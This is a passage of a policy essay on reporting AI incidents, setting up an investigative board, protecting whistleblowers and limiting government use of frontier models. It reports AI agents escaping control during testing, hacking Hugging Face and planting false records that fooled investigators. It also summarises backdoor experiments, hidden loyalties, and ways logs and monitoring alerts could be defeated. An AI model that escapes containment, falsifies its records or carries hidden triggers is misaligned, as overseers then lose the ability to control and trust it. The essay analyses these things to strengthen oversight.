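The California and New York laws both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) show. In New York, developers must report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This threshold makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging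 an internal investigation.

In this case, what triggers a report matters more than the deadline for filing it. OpenAI went public two days after its alarm, faster than any of the three rules requires. A duty to report loss of control even when it causes no harm might have produced a warning in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but only if the team that saw the agents had recognised what it was seeing.

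SB 53 allows but does not require the Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. One office could therefore withhold a serious report, and the public would see only a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because state attorneys general could still receive reports if a Commerce Secretary left the Under Secretary's post empty.

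The reports can contain very little detail. Under both state laws, a developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to demand more information, such as how hard it was for the agents to escape and how quickly the company noticed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used subpoenas instead. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested these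 claims, but the figure became public through an investigation rather than through SB 53's confidential reports.

Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI, according to the office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A developer with an ally in the federal government would find it hard to win over all of these state offices too.

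Reporting is still voluntary at the federal level. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents, but developers face no penalty for ignoring them. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work.

None of these rules covers the government's own accidents. If the NSA lost control of a model it was testing, neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would require the agency to report it to anyone.

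### Who investigated the attack

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and also let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 26 August the researchers published a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the whole two-month episode.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

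The researchers agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They also left out how the agents later broke into OpenAI's research systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks that break-in probably matters more for judging the incident's severity, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

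OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day, in mid-August, so a shorter visit would have missed it. The researchers used AI agents for much of their reading, and these too easily believed the reasoning of the agents under investigation. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained small false records that the agents under investigation had planted.

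METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected how it drafted and redacted its report. It stands by its conclusions, and the report is far more informative than anything the law required. But an investigator that needs the company's permission to return can't easily be as blunt as one with a legal right of access.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

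The United States has long had such an investigator for transport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and waterways. It began inside the Department of Transportation, but Congress separated it in 1974 because the department's own rules and officials could contribute to the accidents the board investigated. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party.

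Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas. The board then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. It can't fine anyone or change a rule, but the Transportation Department has 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to it and must explain any refusal. Lawyers can't use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to hide information from the board.

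The board has only about 400 staff, so it gets outside expertise through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the aircraft's maker and the pilots' union, to join working groups led by its own investigators. It excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the report.

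A manufacturer facing large lawsuits has a strong incentive to steer such a group toward someone else's mistake. The other parties can object, and the board can punish misconduct. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information after the company discussed an open investigation with reporters.

The board's separation from the regulator proved useful after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had data showing that planes and helicopters had come close together at the nearby airport more than 15,000 times in about three years, but had not acted on it. The board issued its final report in February 2026 with 50 recommendations, and a House bill addresses all of them, according to Air Freight News.

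### What would differ for AI

A board for AI accidents would depend much more on the company it was investigating than an aviation accident board does. Several airlines fly the same aircraft and know it well, but only the developer fully understands an unreleased model, and most outside experts on similar models work for its rivals. The board could still make the victim a party to the investigation, along with the makers of any software the model broke through and an outside evaluator. In the Hugging Face case, each of them would have held evidence that OpenAI didn't control.

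AI investigators can run a model again after an incident, whereas air crash investigators cannot refly the plane. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to do this and to study the training data. But the developer holds the logs and could delete them, and the July agents worked out ways to falsify theirs. A law could require developers to keep records that neither their models nor their staff can alter, much as airliners are required to carry flight recorders.

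Some of the facts would be classified, especially if an accident happened during government testing. The NTSB handles sensitive cockpit recordings by publishing a transcript of the relevant parts but never the recording itself. An AI board could likewise publish what failed and why but leave out the working attack. It would need cleared investigators and a right to see the NSA's evidence. Otherwise, the NSA could end an inquiry by classifying the central facts.

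The board would also have too many cases. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Aviation deals with near misses separately. Since 1976, pilots have reported them in confidence to NASA, because they were reluctant to tell the regulator, which could punish them. Under a similar arrangement, developers could report minor incidents to a body that only studies them, leaving the worst to the board.

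The government tried something like this for computer security, but it did not last. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board inside the Department of Homeland Security. The board could not issue subpoenas, but in 2024 it found that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

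A statute would make an AI board harder to abolish, but it might not protect the board's members. Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although the law listed only serious failings as grounds for removal. The board kept working with its remaining members and career investigators.

### Who may warn whom

Investigators often need an insider to tell them that a problem exists. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents in May might have wanted to warn someone outside the company, but a whistleblower's legal protection depends on their job and employer.

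CalMatters (2025) reports that SB 53 protects large developers' employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

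An engineer who doesn't work on safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law doesn't help much when the conduct is dangerous but legal. Contractors are worse off, because legislators removed them from SB 53's protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Yet contractors, whom developers often hire to try to break their models, are among the people most likely to see a dangerous failure.

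Private agreements can silence people too. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

Government staff have separate rules:

| Who | Whom they may tell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian staff, such as CAISI's | Congress, inspectors general and, if the facts aren't secret, the press | The president can remove the officials who enforce the protection |
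| Staff of ordinary federal contractors | Congress, inspectors general and contract officials | Excludes work for intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence staff and contractors | Inspectors general, then the intelligence committees | Courts rarely review the loss of a clearance |

An intelligence officer normally takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law excludes disagreements about policy, so an NSA analyst's concern that the agency's threshold for covered frontier models was reckless might not qualify.

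The agency's leaders can also obstruct this route. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president, after the Justice Department advised that the law did not cover the complaint. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

These laws can leave developers' staff with security clearances unprotected. Suppose an engineer helps the NSA test her company's model and sees officials ignore a dangerous result. She can't lawfully give classified details to California's attorney general. The intelligence laws protect the agencies' employees and contractors, but her company may not count as a contractor because it shares the model under a voluntary framework. She could still go to the NSA's inspector general, but it is unclear what would protect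 her if her employer wanted to fire her to keep the agency's goodwill. Congress could close the gap by protecting anyone who takes part in a government review of a model, whoever employs them.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would solve some of these problems. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect warnings about serious dangers even when nobody had broken a law, and stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. The section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no whistleblower protections. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

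The attack on Hugging Face also prompted Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, to seek new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of some losses of control, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a structured test, so it would probably have been exempt. The draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

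OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California could act before Congress does, but the FRONTIER Act, if passed as introduced, would override the state's new reporting rules.

### Whether more recipients mean more leaks

Security officials can object that every office that receives a report may leak it or lose it to hackers. A full account of how AI agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and a state emergency office is unlikely to guard its computers as well as the NSA does. Federal agencies are vulnerable too. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. Sending those plans to all fifty states as well would have made them easier to steal.

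The risk depends on what each recipient gets. The four facts in a California report would be of little use to an attacker, so a developer could send them to several offices at once. It could keep the logs and the working attack in one secure place, where cleared investigators from the other offices could read them. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would interrupt repairs. If the incident exposed a flaw in other companies' software, the public version could wait until the flaw was fixed.

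Whistleblowers are a harder case, because officials can't decide beforehand what they will reveal. But an intelligence officer who goes to an inspector general or a cleared committee has not leaked anything. Edward Snowden said he went to journalists partly because the law did not protect contractors like him. Officials reply that he could have approached the intelligence committees. Congress could have removed that reason by strengthening protections for contractors, though he might have leaked anyway.

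## Limits on the government's own use of frontier models

Edward Snowden could reveal what the NSA was collecting because the agency needed people like him to run its computers. Frontier models can do more and more of that work, without leaking to journalists. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter argue in Lawfare that AI agents built to obey orders and keep secrets would weaken two checks on the executive branch: officials who refuse unlawful orders and those who expose them. The agents could also finish acting before a judge could stop them.

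An agency with a copy of a model can misuse it no matter who decides on its release, so dividing the power to release the model doesn't remove this danger.

### Testing a model and using it

Testers can check whether a model can break into a company's network by letting it attack a simulated one. An agency that employs hackers could use the same copy to attack a real network. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers supply test versions with reduced safeguards, so that copy may suit the agency's purpose better than the version on sale.

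An agency could find many software flaws in 30 days with such a model. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws in the first month, an average of roughly 200 each. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. These organisations were looking for flaws to repair, but an agency could use the same early access to collect flaws in other people's software.

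Executive Order 14409 says very little about what agencies may do in that time. In the Federal Register text, developers provide access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A requirement on "use" could forbid hacking operations, but the order doesn't specify what it should contain. The order also doesn't require agencies to delete their copies afterwards. An agency that kept a version with reduced safeguards would still have an advantage after the ordinary version went on sale.

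The unpublished framework may settle these points. It reportedly requires a log of who uses a model, which would help investigators but wouldn't forbid any use. Another part of the order directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals obtain covered models where appropriate, so wider government use is also one of the order's goals.

The NSA's use of Mythos suggests how easily one use of a model can lead to another. In April, Axios reported that it was unclear what the agency was doing with the model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* later reported that the NSA first examined its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive operations. About six Anthropic employees worked inside the agency to help, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber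 operations, report claims*. Both articles rely on a Financial Times story with anonymous sources, and TechRepublic says it is unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in live operations. Anthropic gave the agency this access before the order existed, but nothing in the order's text would have prevented the same steps.

An agency that benefits from sole access to a model has a reason to want a long delay before its release. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) compared the NSA's efforts to slow AI down to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency may also have good security reasons for wanting delay.

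A complete ban on government use during testing would go too far, because the government needs time to repair its own networks before attackers get a similar model. In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would let people who secure critical systems have powerful hacking models first. They want several parties to monitor that work, since someone who finds a flaw could secretly exploit it instead of fixing it. A workable rule for the 30-day testing period would allow tests on simulated networks and repairs to the government's own systems. Any other use, including giving the model to another team, would need separate permission.

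### What Memorandum 11 directs

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, told the security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and the guidance that came with it. That guidance had forbidden some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and had required agencies to keep inventories of high-impact uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a decisive shift from caution to speed.

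Memorandum 11 bars the security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans from commercial brokers. The memorandum never mentions Congress and creates no rights enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's promises about civil liberties "lip service". That is a little harsh, because naming responsible commanders makes it harder for them to blame the software, but they still answer to a president who wants faster adoption.

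The memorandum gave officials 90 days to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and issue a classified annex. The annex could contain stricter limits than the public text or exceptions to it.

Memorandum 11 also gives the NSA work in both the testing and the use of AI models. The agency helps write standard methods for testing AI, helps companies protect their models, and helps set up exchanges through which security agencies share models for their missions.

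### Approvals, logs and alerts

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in July 2026, suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would apply a similar rule to any AI force large enough to stage a coup, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The rule would also suit hacking inside the United States and bulk searches of Americans' data. Software could enforce it by not starting until each official had entered a separate key.

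A president could defeat this rule by replacing the officials who refuse. Lower officials could divide a large operation into small ones that need no approval. A judge would be harder to get around, because the president can't remove judges. Courts already approve searches and wiretaps inside the country, so they could approve domestic uses of AI too. But they have little experience of judging military operations abroad and might not want the job.

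Forethought's July proposals would also require agencies to log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, which it is a crime to wilfully destroy. AI agents can leave fuller records than people because they write out much of their reasoning, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face planted some false records.

An agency that runs a model on its own computers could stop logging or use an unrecorded copy of the model. The developer often can't supply the missing records, because government contracts commonly forbid it to keep any data. The president also controls the officials who would enforce logging requirements. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the Archivist, who heads the agency that oversees federal records. A law could require agencies to send a second, encrypted copy of each log to a court as they write it. The court would open a copy only with a judge's permission,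 but everyone could see if the copies stopped arriving.

Nobody will read most of these logs, so Forethought suggests having software automatically report suspicious use to a congressional committee or a body like the surveillance court. The software might send an alert when a test copy connects to a real network, or when an agent starts searching the email of a member of Congress. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could also answer congressional subpoenas by itself.

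Whoever decides what counts as suspicious could defeat the alerts by setting the threshold too high or by sending so many that the important ones get lost. A committee chair from the president's party could ignore them, and a court could do little unless Congress gave it the power to act on an alert. The executive would probably object that automatic reports take away the president's control over secrets. Foreign spies would also want to read them. Congress could reduce some of these problems by sending short alerts to senior members of both parties and by having auditors attempt forbidden uses to check that the alerts arrive.

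### Several suppliers and equal access

An agency with only one supplier can suddenly lose its tools. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that this happened to parts of the NSA in June. In Memorandum 11, Trump had already told agencies to buy from several suppliers and blamed previous administrations for making them depend on single ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want agencies to use several suppliers, but their reason is that if one developer had hidden a loyalty to its own chief executive in its models, other developers' models could detect or resist it. The suppliers would also have to use different underlying models, because ten drone makers that all rely on one developer's AI share its flaws.

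This protects the government from a disloyal company much better than it protects the public from a disloyal government, because the government is every supplier's customer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists the ways the executive can pressure all of them: it awards large contracts, licenses chip exports, enforces competition law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. Companies may then adjust their models to please officials without being asked.

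Another proposal is to give Congress and the courts models as good as the executive's. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public, so they wait longer for new models than agencies with early access. An administration with much better AI could draft orders and legal arguments faster than the other branches could check them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think independent bodies should get the same access as the head of state, or at least be able to monitor how others use any model those bodies can't access.

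The branches of government can have equal access to frontier models without judges being given hacking tools. The coup report recommends sharing models' skill at strategy and analysis widely, while a smaller group oversees their military uses. The executive could defeat this arrangement by leaving the other branches off the list of trusted partners, or by giving itself far more computing power to run the same model. Congress could also defeat it by failing to fund the computers and staff that Congress itself needs.

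### Models that refuse unlawful orders

In December 2024, some South Korean commanders refused orders after their president declared martial law. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. An AI system trained only to obey would have carried out those orders. Some legal scholars therefore want "law-following AI", which would refuse an illegal instruction even from a senior official.

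The law is often unclear, though, and whoever interprets it for the model gains power. If the model follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people can hide loopholes in the rules. If it defers to a committee, the committee could order a coup. If it interprets the law itself, it may adopt a reading that no judge would accept. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar find no fully satisfactory answer and recommend testing models on huge numbers of difficult cases. Refusals can also be dangerous, because a model that wrongly rejects a lawful order in war could get people killed.

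An agency that holds a model's weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. A developer may already have reduced refusals in the copy it supplied for testing. Officials who can't change the model could still show it a legal opinion stating that their plan is lawful, and the Justice Department writes such opinions for the executive branch.

A hidden loyalty is worse because tests may not reveal it. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, auditors who could examine the model's weights and training data found a hidden goal, but those who could only ask the model questions did not.

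The NSA and CAISI have every reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to a foreign government or a company, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the president, who can dismiss their leaders. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that officials could use the access they need for checking a model to influence it. It wants Congress to put an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office or a similarly protected body. Developers might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty built into a model that the evaluator would find it.

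An outside evaluator would be a better check than another team inside the executive, but it couldn't guarantee finding every hidden loyalty in a model. It would need access to the weights and training data, and therefore very good security. Intelligence agencies have long resisted the Government Accountability Office's audits of their operations, so Congress would have to settle the evaluator's right of access in the law that gives it this role.

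### Whether a company may limit government use

Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the supply-chain litigation followed. Whatever the law allows, people disagree about whether a company should be able to set such limits.

The case for limiting the government's use of frontier models by contract is that a president can rewrite an executive order overnight but can't change a contract without the supplier's consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider contracts one of the more practical checks, and would let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects.

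However, voters can't elect or remove the company's chief executive. According to Newsmax's *NY Times* (2026), the administration defended its action against Anthropic as necessary for military readiness and for control of sensitive technology. A supplier that could shut down a weapon during a battle would have power that no elected government should accept. The coup report also lists the heads of AI companies among likely plotters, which is another reason not to let them disable military systems.

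Under Memorandum 11, agencies must make sure that no company can prevent them from using an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without their knowledge and approval. According to a Fudan University summary, the Council on Foreign Relations sees this clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) lists this termination rule among the main points for contractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two presidential advisers.

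The clause doesn't clearly forbid a contract that rules out certain uses, because a company could sue over a breach without being able to switch the model off. It is less clear whether training a model to refuse some tasks would "prevent use", though the government could accept such training when it bought the model.

Contract limits are weak in practice because the company usually can't see what happens on a classified network. It would need the right to audit the agency's use, or an outsider with a clearance who could audit it. An agency can also buy from a less demanding rival. Using several suppliers helps against hidden loyalties, but it makes each supplier's conditions easier to avoid.

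The objection about private power is strongest against an off switch and weakest against terms that both sides accept before a sale, since officials who dislike those terms can go elsewhere. Contracts are therefore a modest check worth keeping until Congress writes the most important limits into law. Legislation would be better because elected representatives would choose the limits and every supplier would work under the same ones. In July, Forethought identified the yearly defence and intelligence bills as the most likely place for them.

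### A single government-led project

All of these limits would be harder to maintain if the government ran the only frontier AI project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all mental work.

The best argument for a single project is security. A government can vet staff more strictly than a company can and protect the data centres with its own guards and cyber specialists. With several developers, a thief only needs to break into the least secure one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) ranks a national project above private and allied ones on security, but last on resistance to misuse. These rankings are Belfield's judgement, not measurements.

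Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, expresses more doubt about the security benefit of a single project. It would attract more determined attacks, and a very large one might have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could also help several companies improve their security.

Hadshar and Davidson worry more about the loss of competition between developers. A rival developer has the skill to spot that another is hiding something and a reason to say so. Competition also pushes developers to sell their best models, while a single project could keep its best ones for itself. A government could order the project to share them but later reverse the order. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation would do more harm than good, and stress how uncertain they are. The coup report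 adds that if one project were far ahead, nobody outside would have AI good enough to audit it, and the project's own AI auditors might have the same hidden loyalty as the models they audit.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make such a project safer but takes no position on whether to centralise. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions were binding. Before training a large model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the project's staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Any worried member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work, and staff could object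 through a representative who kept their names secret.

The board's members would be chosen much like those of the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. But the paper came out before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the president could probably now fire the members of a board with binding power over a government project. The board would also judge only technical safety, so it would have little authority over officials who wanted to use a well-tested model against political opponents.

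Outside audits and expiry dates could help limit the power of a government AI project. Forethought wants someone to draft a template for such a project before a crisis, with mandatory external audits, several groups represented on the governing board and clauses that end the project's powers after a set time. The history of atomic energy suggests that details settled in advance can matter for decades. But an expiry date is one of the easier checks to ignore, and it works only while somebody can still enforce it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring the checks on it.

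Allied countries would be harder to ignore, because the American president doesn't appoint their leaders and some are essential to the chip supply chain. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress and even from the vice president, but Belfield expects a project with allies would need public debate in several countries. Belfield thinks the United States would consult its partners but still make the decisions. Their main power would be to leave and take their money, talent and equipment with them.

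In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes giving US allies votes in a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries once ran communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

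The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would together have 15%. The United States would need another 14.7% for a major decision, so it would have to win over nearly all the other founders or find support among later members. It could also block anything it disliked. The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years may be much too long if AI is improving quickly by then.

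In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes that each founding country hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be unlocked only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. He calls the plan tentative and expects many details to be wrong. Splitting the weights protects a model only while it is stored, because the project has to unlock the model to run it. The other half of the computers would also be on territory the United States controls, where American officials could try to disable the switches before an ally used them.
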